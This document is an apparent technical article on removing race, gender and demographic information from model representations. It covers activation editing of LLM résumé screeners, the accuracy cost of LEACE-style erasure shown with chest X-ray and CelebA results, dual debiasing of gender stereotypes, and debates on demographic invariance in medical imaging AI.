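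Anti-bias instructions have also failed outside hiring. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) tested models that sort emergency patients by urgency and measured how often changing the patient's gender changed the result. A fairness instruction raised that rate from 9.9% to 38.1% for GPT-4.1-Nano, and from 12.7% to 34.3% for Mistral-Small-3.2. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that instructions to disregard race and gender reduced bias only partly and moved the models' answers further from those they gave when that information was missing.

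### Moving every activation to the midpoint

Karvonen and Marks took the editing method from Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, who had used it to study why models refuse requests. They found the directions for race and gender using a separate set of short, machine-written scenarios about decisions such as hiring and lending. The procedure has four steps at each layer.

1. Average the activations over all tokens for each group, which gives two means, $r_+$ and $r_-$.
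2. Subtract one mean from the other and divide each number in the result by its standard deviation $\sigma$, so that numbers that vary a lot anyway count for less. Rescale the result to length one and call it $u$.
3. Find the point halfway between the groups along this direction: $b = \tfrac12\big(\langle r_+, u\rangle + \langle r_-, u\rangle\big)$.
4. While the model is running, move every activation $v$ to that halfway point, for race and gender together:

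$$v' = v - \sum_{d}\big(\langle v, u_d\rangle - b_d\big)\,u_d .$$

In the first toy résumé model, $u$ is (1, 0) and $b$ is 2, so the logistics planner again moves to (2, 5). Unlike LEACE's target, this midpoint would stay the same if three quarters of the fitting data came from men.

The edit applies to every token at every layer, so if a later layer recomputes the candidate's race from the text, the next edit can erase it again.

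The scaling in step 2 can leave some difference between the group means. In the second toy model, the groups differ by (1, 1) and the variances are 2 and 1. Dividing by the standard deviations gives a direction of about (0.58, 0.82), and after the edit the group means still differ by about (0.20, −0.14), a sixth of the original distance. A new linear probe could therefore still detect gender, which it couldn't do after LEACE. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that the standard way of erasing a concept by steering (adding or subtracting a direction) is a special case of LEACE. The scaled version generally isn't a special case of LEACE.

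### Equal rates, reached in different ways

The edit nearly closed the gaps. The table shows interview rates in the Meta test, averaged over the four instructions, and the percentage-point change in score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | White, before | Black, before | White, after | Black, after | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 33.9% | 45.5% | 33.2% | 32.7% | −0.1 |
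| Gemma-2 27B | 78.5% | 80.7% | 79.5% | 79.1% | −0.5 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 81.2% | 85.1% | 86.5% | 86.9% | −1.1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 48.3% | 58.6% | 66.9% | 67.1% | −3.7 |

Karvonen and Marks report that the gaps remaining after the edit were typically under 1% and always below 2.5% across all their tests. Those figures are averages over the four instructions, so gaps in opposite directions cancel. After the edit, Gemma-3 12B favoured women by 5.4 points under one instruction and men by 3.2 under another, but its average gap across all four was less than a point. The gaps were still far smaller than with the instructions alone.

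In early trials, setting the projection to zero rather than to the midpoint worked for Gemma-2 and Mistral but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Karvonen and Marks suspect that this is related to Gemma-3's unusually large activations.

The interview rates are less reassuring. Mistral's gap closed because the rate for Black candidates fell to the level for White candidates, roughly as one would expect from removing a bonus. With Gemma-3 12B, the two groups started at 48% and 59%, and both ended well above 59%, with 67% of all candidates interviewed. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in average rates mainly to the correction of bias, but closing the gap didn't require raising both groups above the higher starting rate. The edit must have changed something else about how this model judges résumés. In a test with General Motors' details and an instruction to accept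 only the top 10%, the edit raised the same model's interview rate from about 59% to about 74%.

On the bare prompts, where there was little bias to begin with, average rates moved by at most 1.8 points. But nobody had ranked the candidates by merit, so a screener that ignored the résumés completely would also have passed, and the test can't show whether an edited screener picks better people.

### When only a college hints at race

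The college test bears on the objection about proxies. Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added one line to each résumé, listing active membership in a college's alumni technology network. The historically Black colleges were Howard in Washington and Morehouse in Atlanta, and the mostly White ones were Georgetown in Washington and Emory in Atlanta.

Mistral and Gemma-3 12B favoured the Howard and Morehouse candidates by 7.6 points on average, and the other two models did so by 2 to 3 points. After the edit, the average gap was about 1 point or less for three of the models. For Gemma-3 12B, it reversed to 2.2 points in favour of the Georgetown and Emory candidates.

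This is impressive because the race direction came from the synthetic scenarios, without any college labels. The edit seems to work because the model represents race similarly whether the clue is a name or a college.

A college also signals prestige, as Karvonen and Marks acknowledge. In *When Names Change Verdicts* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026), swapping credentials or prestige changed 5.8% of models' decisions on average, compared with 2.2% for swapping names or race. Still, prestige probably doesn't explain the original gap, since the models would have to rate Howard as more prestigious than Georgetown. Erasing a direction for race removed most of the gap, which is better evidence that race was the cause. It isn't conclusive, because the direction could also have carried other associations.

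The test also used a fairly easy proxy, a single line naming a college. A real résumé might hint at race through an address, a church and a fraternity together, and the test did not cover such combinations.

### How far the result carries

The 12% figure is not typical of language models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications for real job postings. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.1 points. Models from 2024 onwards either favoured Black names by at most 3 points or had no significant gap, and GPT-5.4-mini had no significant gap for race or gender. The prompts named the employer but didn't describe its culture, which may explain some of the difference from the 12% figure. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) ran a modified version of Karvonen and Marks's task on three smaller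 models and found no significant gaps in hiring rates.

These studies test for bias but not whether affine editing removes it, and related interventions have had mixed results. Karvonen and Marks used only IT résumés, with very little description of the job. The choice of IT may have favoured their method, since *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) found that switching off race-related features greatly reduced racial bias for technical professions but could increase it for manual ones. In medicine, *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025) reports that setting such features to zero had no effect on the output in three of five tasks. Neither paper's intervention was affine editing, so these results don't refute it, but they make it risky to assume that an edit tested on IT workers would also work for warehouse staff or patients.

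An edit for race and gender also leaves other biases unchanged or makes them worse. Wang, Shen and Thaler found that post-trained models chose disabled candidates about 6% less often than otherwise identical ones, and Karvonen and Marks did not test for disability bias. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) applied four other methods to ten models and found that reducing one kind of bias often made the models less useful in general.

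Equal interview rates also don't show that race has gone from the representation. Karvonen and Marks say they set out to neutralise the influence of race and gender on decisions, without necessarily erasing the concepts. They tested whether the model relied on race and gender, not whether it still encoded them. Even an unedited model can encode race without relying on it. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) is a preliminary draft by two Bank of England researchers writing in a personal capacity. They gave models mortgage applications that differed only in racially associated names. Approval rates were equal, but the internal difference between the two groups grew from layer to layer. Amplifying that difference and adding it back at sensitive layers reversed many of the decisions. An employer who only needs even-handed decisions may not mind if race can still be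 read from the representation, as long as nothing makes the model start using it again.

Karvonen and Marks did not compare their edit with training the model to disregard race, so their results show that erasure worked better than instructions, but not that it works better than teaching. They also chose a task in which race and gender should not count at all, unlike the case of the synagogue hiring its director. They tested every résumé under all the identities, so race and gender were unrelated to qualifications. In a real pool of applicants they often are related, as with the planner's parental leave.

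## Estimating the cost when the concept and the task are correlated

When two groups really differ in what a model is supposed to predict, erasing group information also removes some of the information needed for the prediction. Karvonen and Marks's test couldn't show this loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that linear predictors cannot avoid it and derives a formula for estimating it in advance.

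In their main example, a hospital wants to share embeddings, one representation per chest X-ray, so that others can train detectors of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) without receiving the images. The embeddings also reveal whether the patient has a chest tube, a treatment for a collapsed lung and therefore part of the patient's medical history. The hospital could erase the tube information from the embeddings before sharing them. The task label is $W$ (pneumothorax) and the concept is $Z$ (tube).

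He and colleagues used CANDID-PTX, a collection of 19,237 radiographs from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand. Of the 1,423 images with a visible tube, 1,253 (88%) also show a pneumothorax, compared with 1,943 (11%) of the 17,814 images without one. The difference between the two shares, 0.77, which He and colleagues call $\beta$, measures the association between task and concept.

### Why equal averages distort the task

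A score that gets pneumothorax right on average has a mean of 1 for images of collapsed lungs and 0 for all other images, with or without a tube. Since 88% of the images with a tube show a collapsed lung, their average score is 0.88. The images without a tube average 0.11. The gap of 0.77 arises entirely because collapsed lungs are more common among patients with tubes.

After LEACE, no weighted sum of the embedding's numbers can behave like this, because linear guardedness forces every such sum to have the same average in both groups. A linear score could still satisfy the constraint by having the same average for collapsed lungs as for other images, but then it would be nearly useless as a detector. Otherwise it has to cancel the gap of 0.77 somehow, for example by scoring every image with a tube 0.77 lower:

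| Average score | No tube | Tube |
|---|---|---|
| No pneumothorax | 0 | −0.77 |
| Pneumothorax | 1 | 0.23 |
| Whole group | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The two groups now have equal average scores, as required. But among patients with a collapsed lung, the average is 0.23 for those with a tube and 1 for those without, so anyone who knows that a patient has a collapsed lung can use the score to guess whether there is a tube. The score is also worse at detecting collapsed lungs, because patients who have both a collapsed lung and a tube average 0.23, not much more than the 0 of patients with neither.

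The general proof takes a few lines. Let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_0$ be the shares of pneumothorax with and without a tube. In group $z$, let $m_z$ be the average score of images without pneumothorax and $d_z$ the amount by which pneumothorax raises it. The group's average is then $m_z + \pi_z d_z$, and guardedness makes the two averages equal:

$$m_1 - m_0 = \pi_0 d_0 - \pi_1 d_1 .$$

If, among images with the same diagnosis, the score's average is the same with or without a tube, then $m_1 = m_0$ and $d_1 = d_0 = d$, and the equation reduces to $\beta d = 0$. Since $\beta$ is not zero, $d$ must be zero, so the score's average no longer depends on pneumothorax.

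The proof holds for any distribution of scores and for every linear eraser that achieves guardedness. It helps explain why the refitted profession classifier in the biographies test of *LEACE* regained much of its gender gap. Some professions have more women than others, so a linear classifier that still works after the erasure has to keep some gender difference within professions.

### Independence and separation

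Fairness researchers know a more general version of this conflict, between independence and separation. A score satisfies independence if it has the same distribution in every group. It satisfies separation if it has the same distribution in every group among people with the same true outcome.

Suppose that 30% of the men and 20% of the women who apply for a job would do it well. A screener passes 80% of the good candidates and 10% of the poor ones, regardless of gender, so it satisfies separation. It passes 31% of the men and 24% of the women, so it violates independence. To equalise the two pass rates, the employer would have to treat equally good men and women differently, or make passing unrelated to ability.

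Linear guardedness is a weak form of independence that concerns only averages. Erasers that also remove nonlinear traces face the same conflict. He and colleagues prove that if a representation is fully independent of $Z$ but still carries information about $W$, and the two are associated, it must reveal something about $Z$ among cases with the same $W$. A fully independent representation can leak in this way even when $Z$ and $W$ are not associated. Suppose the representation is a number that is 1 when a patient has exactly one of the two, a collapsed lung or a tube, and 0 otherwise. If each were present independently with probability one half, the number alone would carry no information about the tube, but the number and the diagnosis together would determine whether the patient has one.

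Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, quantify the conflict for learned representations. For a yes-or-no decision, their bound is

$$|\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}| \le \frac{\varepsilon + \rho}{|p_a - p_b|},$$

where TPR and FPR are the shares of good and poor candidates who pass, $p_a$ and $p_b$ are the shares of good candidates in the two groups, $\varepsilon$ is the gap in overall pass rates, and $\rho$ is the larger of the gaps in TPR and FPR. In the hiring example, the left side is 0.7 and the shares differ by 0.1, so $\varepsilon + \rho$ must be at least 0.07. The screener meets this exactly, with a gap of seven points in pass rates and none in error rates. A pneumothorax detector equally good at its task would need at least 0.54, because the shares there differ by 0.77.

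Smola and Smola also trained three older kinds of "fair" encoder on census data about income and court data about reoffending. Most of the results fell well short of the bound, so these methods hurt performance on the task more than its correlation with the concept requires.

Separation depends on the outcome label being correct. Experts marked the tubes and collapsed lungs in CANDID-PTX, so we can reasonably treat the difference between 88% and 11% as real. Hiring labels are less trustworthy because they may reflect past bias. If an eraser removes a difference that such bias produced, the employer loses nothing of value.

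### Erasers that take the task into account

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces SPLINCE, an eraser designed to protect the task's linear signal. Like LEACE, it makes the group averages equal, but it also keeps the covariance between the representation and the task label unchanged. It removes the concept's direction by moving each point at an angle that preserves this covariance, whereas LEACE makes the smallest possible change. SPLINCE needs task labels, and it fails if the concept and the task have exactly the same direction.

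SPLINCE makes a larger edit than LEACE, and the theorem still applies to it. Because it equalises the group averages and keeps the task signal intact, the tube must remain readable among patients with the same diagnosis. SPLINCE also often has no advantage over LEACE on the task. For a two-valued concept, both erasers discard the same direction, so an unregularised linear model retrained on either version makes identical predictions. On the radiographs, He and colleagues found that retrained linear readers differed by at most 0.009 between the two erasers. The choice of eraser could matter more when a model's later layers stay fixed, because the equivalence doesn't cover that case.

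He and colleagues' own proposal, task-conditional LEACE, changes what the eraser tries to equalise. It computes the difference between the averages with and without a tube twice, once among images with pneumothorax and once among the rest, and removes both directions in the way that changes the embeddings least. The averages with and without a tube are then equal within each diagnosis. They still differ overall, but only by as much as the diagnosis accounts for:

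$$\mathrm{Cov}(E', Z) = (\rho_1 - \rho_0)\,\mathrm{Cov}(E', W),$$

where $E'$ is the erased embedding and $\rho_1$ and $\rho_0$ are the shares of images with a tube among those with and without pneumothorax.

The hospital needs both labels to fit this eraser, but then applies the same formula to every image. That is an advantage over the method in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026), which fits a separate LEACE eraser for each task label and so requires predicting a new image's task label before choosing an eraser.

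Task-conditional LEACE gives up overall guardedness. A probe for tubes will beat chance on the erased embeddings, because collapsed lungs predict tubes. This hardly matters for a hospital that shares embeddings so that others can diagnose pneumothorax, but it matters more for an employer. Erasing gender only among applicants with the same outcome lets men's and women's average scores differ as much as the outcome labels do, so any bias in those labels survives. Global erasure would remove this difference in averages.

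### Predicting the loss for linear detectors

He et al. measure detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

Suppose a linear detector has an AUROC of 0.90 when both patients have a tube or neither does. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, this AUROC can be written as $\Phi(1.28)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. Next, compare a patient who has both a collapsed lung and a tube with one who has neither. These pairs follow the association. In the table of average scores, erasure shrank the gap between two such patients from 1 to 0.23, that is, from $d$ to $(1-\beta)d$. The predicted AUROC for these pairs is therefore

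$$\Phi\big((1-\beta)\cdot 1.28\big).$$

This gives an AUROC of about 0.88 when $\beta$ is 0.1, 0.74 when it is 0.5 and 0.62 when it is 0.77. For the opposite pairs (a collapsed lung without a tube against a tube without a collapsed lung), $1-\beta$ becomes $1+\beta$, and the AUROC rises to 0.99 at $\beta = 0.77$.

Pairs that oppose the association are too rare to make up for the loss. If we randomly pick one image with pneumothorax and one without from CANDID-PTX, the pair follows the association about 39% of the time and opposes it about 0.6% of the time. A detector that started at 0.90 for every kind of pair would drop to about 0.79 overall.

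The formula assumes that scores are normally distributed with the same spread in each of the four combinations of tube and diagnosis, and that pneumothorax raises the score equally with and without a tube. Using it before erasure also assumes that the eraser won't change how the detector ranks patients within a group. The formula applies only to linear detectors, because guardedness doesn't constrain nonlinear ones.

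### Measured losses in X-rays and photographs

For the radiographs, He and colleagues used three encoders, the networks that turn images into embeddings. RAD-DINO learned from chest X-rays, BiomedCLIP from biomedical images with text, and DINOv2 from general images. They fitted the erasers on some patients and tested on others. They also used patients whose tube status is known to train attackers, models that try to detect the tube. The table gives AUROCs for RAD-DINO.

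| | Unedited | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear detector | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Pneumothorax with tube vs. neither, linear detector | 0.949 | 0.614 | 0.887 |
| Pneumothorax without tube vs. neither, linear detector | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |
| Tube within a diagnosis, selected attacker | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
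| Tube within a diagnosis, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

LEACE lowered the linear detector's score by 0.176. He and colleagues attribute 0.128 of this loss to pairs in which only one patient had a tube, which is the part the formula predicts. They had estimated this part at 0.146 from the unedited embeddings. The estimate was too high because the group averages were only roughly equal on new patients. It was still below the total loss because LEACE also worsened rankings within each group. Total losses were similar for DINOv2 (0.169) and BiomedCLIP (0.170), and the formula erred in the same way on both.

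The fourth row shows that erasing the tube made the linear detector worse at finding untreated cases. Task-conditional LEACE also made it worse, but less so. This matters to anyone who wants to erase the tube for a different reason, to force a detector to look at the lung. Pneumothorax detectors are known to use tubes as a shortcut, which is dangerous because the patients who most need a diagnosis don't have a tube yet.

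The small neural network lost only 0.021. Most of the information about pneumothorax was still there, in a form that a weighted sum couldn't use. The same was true of the tube, so nonlinear attackers could still detect it.

Common privacy checks missed this leakage. A linear probe for tubes scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit LEACE, but the method guarantees that score. A better check compares an attacker's AUROC with the AUROC achievable from the diagnosis alone, $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{\beta}{2}$, or 0.886 here. An attacker who saw only the erased embeddings reached 0.804, so the embeddings appeared to reveal nothing beyond the diagnosis. But among cases with the same diagnosis, an attacker who knew the diagnosis reached 0.771, where 0.5 would mean no leakage.

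The linear leakage that the theorem makes unavoidable was a real but modest part of that total. He and colleagues later fitted each eraser on the same embeddings that were being shared, which removes most of the sampling error. After LEACE, a linear attacker reached 0.564 among patients without pneumothorax and 0.530 among those with it. After task-conditional LEACE, the figures were 0.502 and 0.483, roughly chance. Most of the remaining leakage was nonlinear, which neither eraser is designed to remove.

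A different method for medical embeddings did much worse. It subtracts from each embedding the average effect of the patient's own tube status. For a single yes-or-no concept, this is the same operation as Oracle LEACE. That average effect includes the effect of pneumothorax, so the subtraction pushes apart the embeddings of treated and untreated patients with the same diagnosis. After the subtraction, a neural network's AUROC for detecting the tube within a diagnosis rose from 0.877 to 0.944 for RAD-DINO and from 0.803 to 0.946 for BiomedCLIP.

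This evidence is limited because it comes from one hospital and one pair of labels, and only 170 images show a tube without pneumothorax. He and colleagues therefore also used CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labelled with attributes such as smiling and blond hair. They tested 85 pairs of attributes on four general-purpose encoders (CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and MAE). In each pair, one attribute was the task and the other was the concept to erase. The association between the two ranged from 0 to 0.684, with the highest value for smiling and high cheekbones.

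The loss on pairs of photographs that differed in the erased attribute averaged 0.011 to 0.014, depending on the encoder. For the most strongly associated third of attribute pairs, it was 0.031 to 0.039. The formula's advance estimates were off by about 0.003 on average and explained 92% to 96% of the variation between attribute pairs, while a simple regression on the strength of the association explained about half. These results are the best support for using the formula, though they cover only linear detectors on image embeddings.

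The case for task-conditional LEACE is weaker on these photographs. It removed about two thirds of this loss where associations were strong, but did slightly worse than LEACE where they were weakest, probably because it removes two directions instead of one. Over all 85 pairs, the improvement did not pass the statistical test that He and colleagues had fixed in advance. Leakage barely changed with either eraser. After LEACE, attackers kept more than 90% of their advantage over chance at detecting the erased attribute among photographs with the same task label.

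### Estimating the cost before erasing

An employer considering erasing gender from a résumé screener can make the same estimate with a labelled sample and a linear probe. The figures here are invented.

1. Count the four combinations of gender and outcome. Suppose 300 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 women did well in the job, so $\beta$ is 0.10. He and colleagues required at least 50 examples of each combination before fitting an eraser. The employer should also ask how far the outcome label can be trusted, since the estimate treats any failure to reproduce it as a cost.

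2. Train a linear probe for the outcome on the unedited representations and measure its AUROC on new résumés, separately for each kind of pair. Suppose it is 0.80 when both applicants are men or both are women, 0.83 for a successful man against an unsuccessful woman, and 0.77 for a successful woman against an unsuccessful man.

3. Predict the last two figures after erasure. Let $q_1$ and $q_0$ be $\Phi^{-1}$ of the AUROC among men and among women, and let $s = \pi_0 q_0 - \pi_1 q_1$, with men as group 1. The predictions are $\Phi(q_1 + s)$ for a successful man against an unsuccessful woman and $\Phi(q_0 - s)$ for the reverse. This version allows the probe to work better for one group than the other. Here both $q$ values are 0.84 and $s$ is −0.084, which gives 0.776 and 0.823.

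4. Weight each change by how common the pair is. Men make up 60% of the successful applicants and women 53% of the unsuccessful ones, so 32% of pairs are of the first kind. By the same reasoning, 19% are of the second. The predicted loss is 0.32 × (0.83 − 0.776) − 0.19 × (0.823 − 0.77), or about 0.007.

5. Allow for damage within each group, which the formula leaves out. It made up about a quarter of the linear detector's loss on the radiographs, but more than half for the CelebA attributes with the weakest associations. The employer might therefore budget for twice the estimate, or about 0.015. That is still far less than the loss on the radiographs, because a $\beta$ of 0.10 is small.

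6. If anything nonlinear will read the erased layer, such as the later layers of a language model, erase a copy and measure the loss directly. On the same copy, train an attacker that knows each applicant's outcome to predict gender, and check its AUROC separately among successful and unsuccessful applicants.

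## Checking which legitimate uses erasure would damage

The estimate so far covers one task whose outcome correlates with the concept. Erasing gender from a shared model also affects tasks where gender should change the answer, such as writing "she" in the logistics planner's reference letter. An engineer can measure this damage before deploying an eraser.

1. List tasks in which the concept should change the answer. For gender, these include pronouns, translation into languages with gendered nouns, questions such as who was the first woman to win a Nobel Prize, and cases like the synagogue choosing its director, where the law allows a distinction. Also list tasks in which the concept should make no difference, because an unedited model would get full marks on the first list alone.
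2. For each task, write pairs of inputs that differ in the concept and in as little else as possible, such as "The king laughed because" and "The queen laughed because".
3. Choose a number to record. For pronouns, a good one is $y = P(\text{he}) - P(\text{she})$ for the next word. The legitimate effect is $y$ for the king minus $y$ for the queen. For "The salesperson laughed because", $y$ itself should be near zero.
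4. Measure it before and after erasure.
5. Measure it again after several random edits of equal size at the same layers.

The random edits show how much of the damage comes from simply disturbing the layer. If erasure cuts the king–queen effect from 0.9 to 0.5 and random edits cut it only to 0.88, most of the loss comes from removing gender. The random edits should match the erasure in average squared change, not just in the number of directions removed. A random direction in a list of 4,096 numbers carries on average 1/4,096 of the variance, so removing one changes almost nothing and makes any eraser look destructive by comparison.

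General benchmarks are a poor substitute for this test. The answers to MMLU questions seldom depend on a person's gender, so a model could keep its score and still lose the ability to call a queen "she".

### The salesperson and the king

*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) introduced the first method for debiasing word vectors. The method removed gender from words like "nurse" but, to preserve legitimate uses, exempted words that are gendered by definition. An exemption list works when each word has one fixed vector. In a language model, the same directions represent gender for both "king" and "salesperson", so an eraser affects both.

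Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025), in *Dual Debiasing*, tried to separate gender stereotypes from factual gender. Their method, 2DAMA, changes a model's weights instead of its activations. It multiplies the weights in the feed-forward part of a layer, which processes each token separately, by a projection derived from LEACE. To fit the projection, they ran 2,409 prompts about professions that are stereotyped by gender but not gendered by definition, and 286 prompts with words like "king" and "queen". Plain LEACE would erase every direction that correlates with the stereotypes, but 2DAMA keeps a direction if its link to stereotypes is weak enough relative to its link to factual gender. A threshold $t$ sets how weak. They edited roughly a third of the model's layers, above the middle.

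They also proved that plain LEACE would leave factual gender intact if the two signals were conditionally independent and occupied perpendicular directions. They consider these conditions unlikely to hold in a real model, so 2DAMA has no such guarantee.

For the test, they took professions that they had not used for fitting. Human annotators had scored each word from −1 (female) to 1 (male), once for stereotype ($x_s$) and once for factual gender ($x_f$). They then fitted

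$$y = a_s x_s + a_f x_f + b .$$

An ideal edit would bring $a_s$ to zero and leave $a_f$ alone.

| Model | $a_s$, unedited | $a_s$, plain LEACE | $a_s$, 2DAMA | $a_f$, unedited | $a_f$, plain LEACE | $a_f$, 2DAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.234 | 0.118 | 0.128 | 0.311 | 0.171 | 0.187 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.244 | 0.098 | 0.119 | 0.322 | 0.159 | 0.206 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.262 | 0.084 | 0.140 | 0.333 | 0.157 | 0.209 |

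2DAMA only partly preserves factual gender. On Llama 2 13B, it removed about half of the stereotype effect but also more than a third of the factual one. Replacing a female-by-definition word with a male-by-definition one that has the same stereotype raised $y$ by 0.64 before the edit and by 0.41 after it. The general preference for "he" ($b$) fell from 0.097 to 0.023.

Some of 2DAMA's advantage over plain LEACE comes from erasing less. On Llama 3 8B, the factual slope was 1.9 times the stereotype slope after plain LEACE, but only 1.5 times after 2DAMA. On Llama 2 13B, the ratio was slightly better after 2DAMA, at 1.7 compared with 1.6 after plain LEACE.

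Measurements inside the layers help explain the loss. The layers encoded factual gender strongly in relatively few directions and stereotypes weakly across hundreds. 2DAMA erased about 99% of the covariance with stereotypes, but also 54% to 69% of the covariance with factual gender. Limisiewicz and colleagues do not report a random edit of equal size for comparison. But general damage probably explains little of the loss, because Llama 2 13B's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose only from 19.68 to 19.90.

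Translation is a harder test, since German and Czech mark gender on most nouns for people. Limisiewicz and colleagues edited ALMA-R, a translation model, and tested it on English sentences in which a pronoun shows a worker's gender. If a mechanic "finished her shift", the German translation should use *Mechanikerin*. The table gives gaps in the F1 score for choosing the right form. The stereotype gap compares workers who fit the stereotype with workers who don't, and a positive gender gap means the model does better on men.

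| | German, stereotype gap | German, gender gap | Czech, stereotype gap | Czech, gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 30.5 | 3.7 | 26.3 | 2.1 |
| Plain LEACE | 20.5 | 10.0 | 21.6 | 17.7 |
| 2DAMA, $t = 0.05$ | 22.6 | 3.3 | 18.0 | 14.6 |
| 2DAMA, $t = 1$ | 22.1 | −10.1 | 22.4 | 7.2 |

Plain LEACE reduced stereotyping in Czech but made the model far worse at translating references to women than to men, presumably because the model falls back on masculine forms when it can't use the pronoun. An engineer who checked only the stereotype gap would have counted this as a success. Preserving more factual gender information helped in Czech, but in German it went too far and left the model worse at translating references to men, so the threshold needs tuning for each language. Translation quality fell slightly for translations out of English and hardly at all for translations into it.

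### Whether a diagnosis should depend on the patient's group

A reader can usually tell from a sentence whether the word "he" is justified, but whether a patient's sex or age should affect the reading of an X-ray depends on the disease. Researchers disagree about how much information about sex and age a model should encode.

*Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues, 2023) argues that removing demographic information is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness. It distinguishes three kinds of invariance. Let $A$ be the patient's group, $Y$ the diagnosis and $Z$ the representation.

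Marginal invariance ($Z \perp A$) is independence applied to the representation instead of the score. Nonlinear erasers aim for this, and it leads to the conflict that made the pneumothorax detector less accurate. A breast cancer model that satisfied it would have to flag men as often as women. Petersen and colleagues cite a proof that if a disease is 20 percentage points more common in one group, such a model's error rates in the two groups must add up to at least 20 points.

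Class-conditional invariance ($Z \perp A \mid Y$) is separation applied to the representation, so it allows disease rates to differ. But one diagnosis can cover very different patients. Suppose most of the sick men in the data have advanced disease and most of the sick women have an early form. To give sick men and sick women the same distribution of representations, the model has to represent some women's early disease the way it represents men's advanced disease. A man and a woman who are equally ill may then get different risk scores because of their sex, which is the kind of treatment the requirement was meant to prevent.

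A model is counterfactually invariant if changing the patient's group, with everything else fixed, leaves its prediction unchanged. It is hard to decide what "everything else" includes. A male version of a woman's chest X-ray might need a different torso, tissue and organ sizes, and her disease might look different too. This also makes the paired test harder to run on X-rays than on sentences about kings.

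Petersen and colleagues add that encoding demographics can be useful. A model might learn on a continuous scale the physiology that matters for a diagnosis, which could serve nonbinary or mixed-race patients better than fixed categories. They call this picture idealised and concede that discouraging a model from encoding demographics more strongly than it needs to may help.

The best evidence on the other side comes from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 models on X-rays from a Boston hospital and tested them on five outside collections, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. They measured each model's fairness gap, the difference between groups in how often it missed disease. A small gap in Boston did not reliably predict a small gap elsewhere, and for 5 of 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient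 attribute, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Among models with acceptable accuracy, those whose representations revealed least about the patient's group had smaller gaps on the outside collections, averaged over 42 settings, than those with the smallest gap in Boston.

They also compared training methods. Adversarial training, which trains the model to keep a second network from predicting the group, produced the smallest outside gaps. This is some evidence that the finding is more than a correlation, although adversarial training changes more than demographic encoding. Fairness traded off against calibration, which requires that a predicted risk of 20% correspond to 20% of patients in every group. For age, models with smaller fairness gaps had larger calibration gaps (a correlation of −0.85).

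Later work on finished models had more mixed results. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, used LEACE to erase sex, race and age together from X-ray embeddings. With BiomedCLIP, classifiers had wrongly called sick patients under 40 healthy 16.7 percentage points more often than sick patients in the reference age group. Erasure cut this gap to 5.4 points and lowered AUROC by about 0.02. With RAD-DINO, the gap fell only from 13.6 to 10.1 points. Patients aged 80 and over did worse after erasure with BiomedCLIP, as their rate of this error went from 2.7 points below the reference group's to 3.5 points above it. The test images came from the same collection as the training images, and the eraser was fitted on data that included the test patients, so the results don't show what would happen at a new hospital.

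In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found no such benefit. Removing age together with two heart conditions lowered overall AUROC by 0.026 and left the gaps between age groups about the same. Removing race narrowed the gap between racial groups only from 0.071 to 0.070.

The two results are compatible because the studies measured different gaps. Kim and colleagues compared AUROC within each group, and Askari and Golnari counted errors at a shared cut-off. Adding 0.2 to every young patient's score doesn't change their ranking, so their AUROC stays the same, but it moves many of them across the cut-off. Linear erasure equalises average scores, so it can correct such a shift without making a classifier better at telling sick young patients from healthy ones.

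Kim and colleagues also measured how much each of 24 attributes mattered to diagnosis. A linear probe read sex with an AUROC of 0.942, but removing sex lowered diagnostic AUROC by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to read (0.774), but removing it lowered diagnostic AUROC by 0.018. Across attributes, the drop in diagnostic AUROC followed the odds ratio, which measures how strongly an attribute goes with a diagnosis, much more closely than it followed how well the probe could read the attribute. When Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison for five attributes with a nonlinear eraser and a matched random edit, the order stayed the same. An engineer should therefore not use a probe to decide which erasures are dangerous.

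Petersen and Yang can both be right if the value of demographic information depends on whether its link to disease holds at other hospitals. Breast cancer is rarer in men at every hospital, so a model without information about sex will do worse everywhere. But young patients at one hospital may be healthier than those at another, and a model that has learned to link youth with health at the first will miss disease at the second. Yang found significant differences in disease rates across sites for most groups, and acknowledges that where sex is a real cause of disease, a model's reliance on it should match the true effect. It also matters that Petersen objects to strict invariance, whereas Yang's fairest models merely encoded less demographic information than the others.

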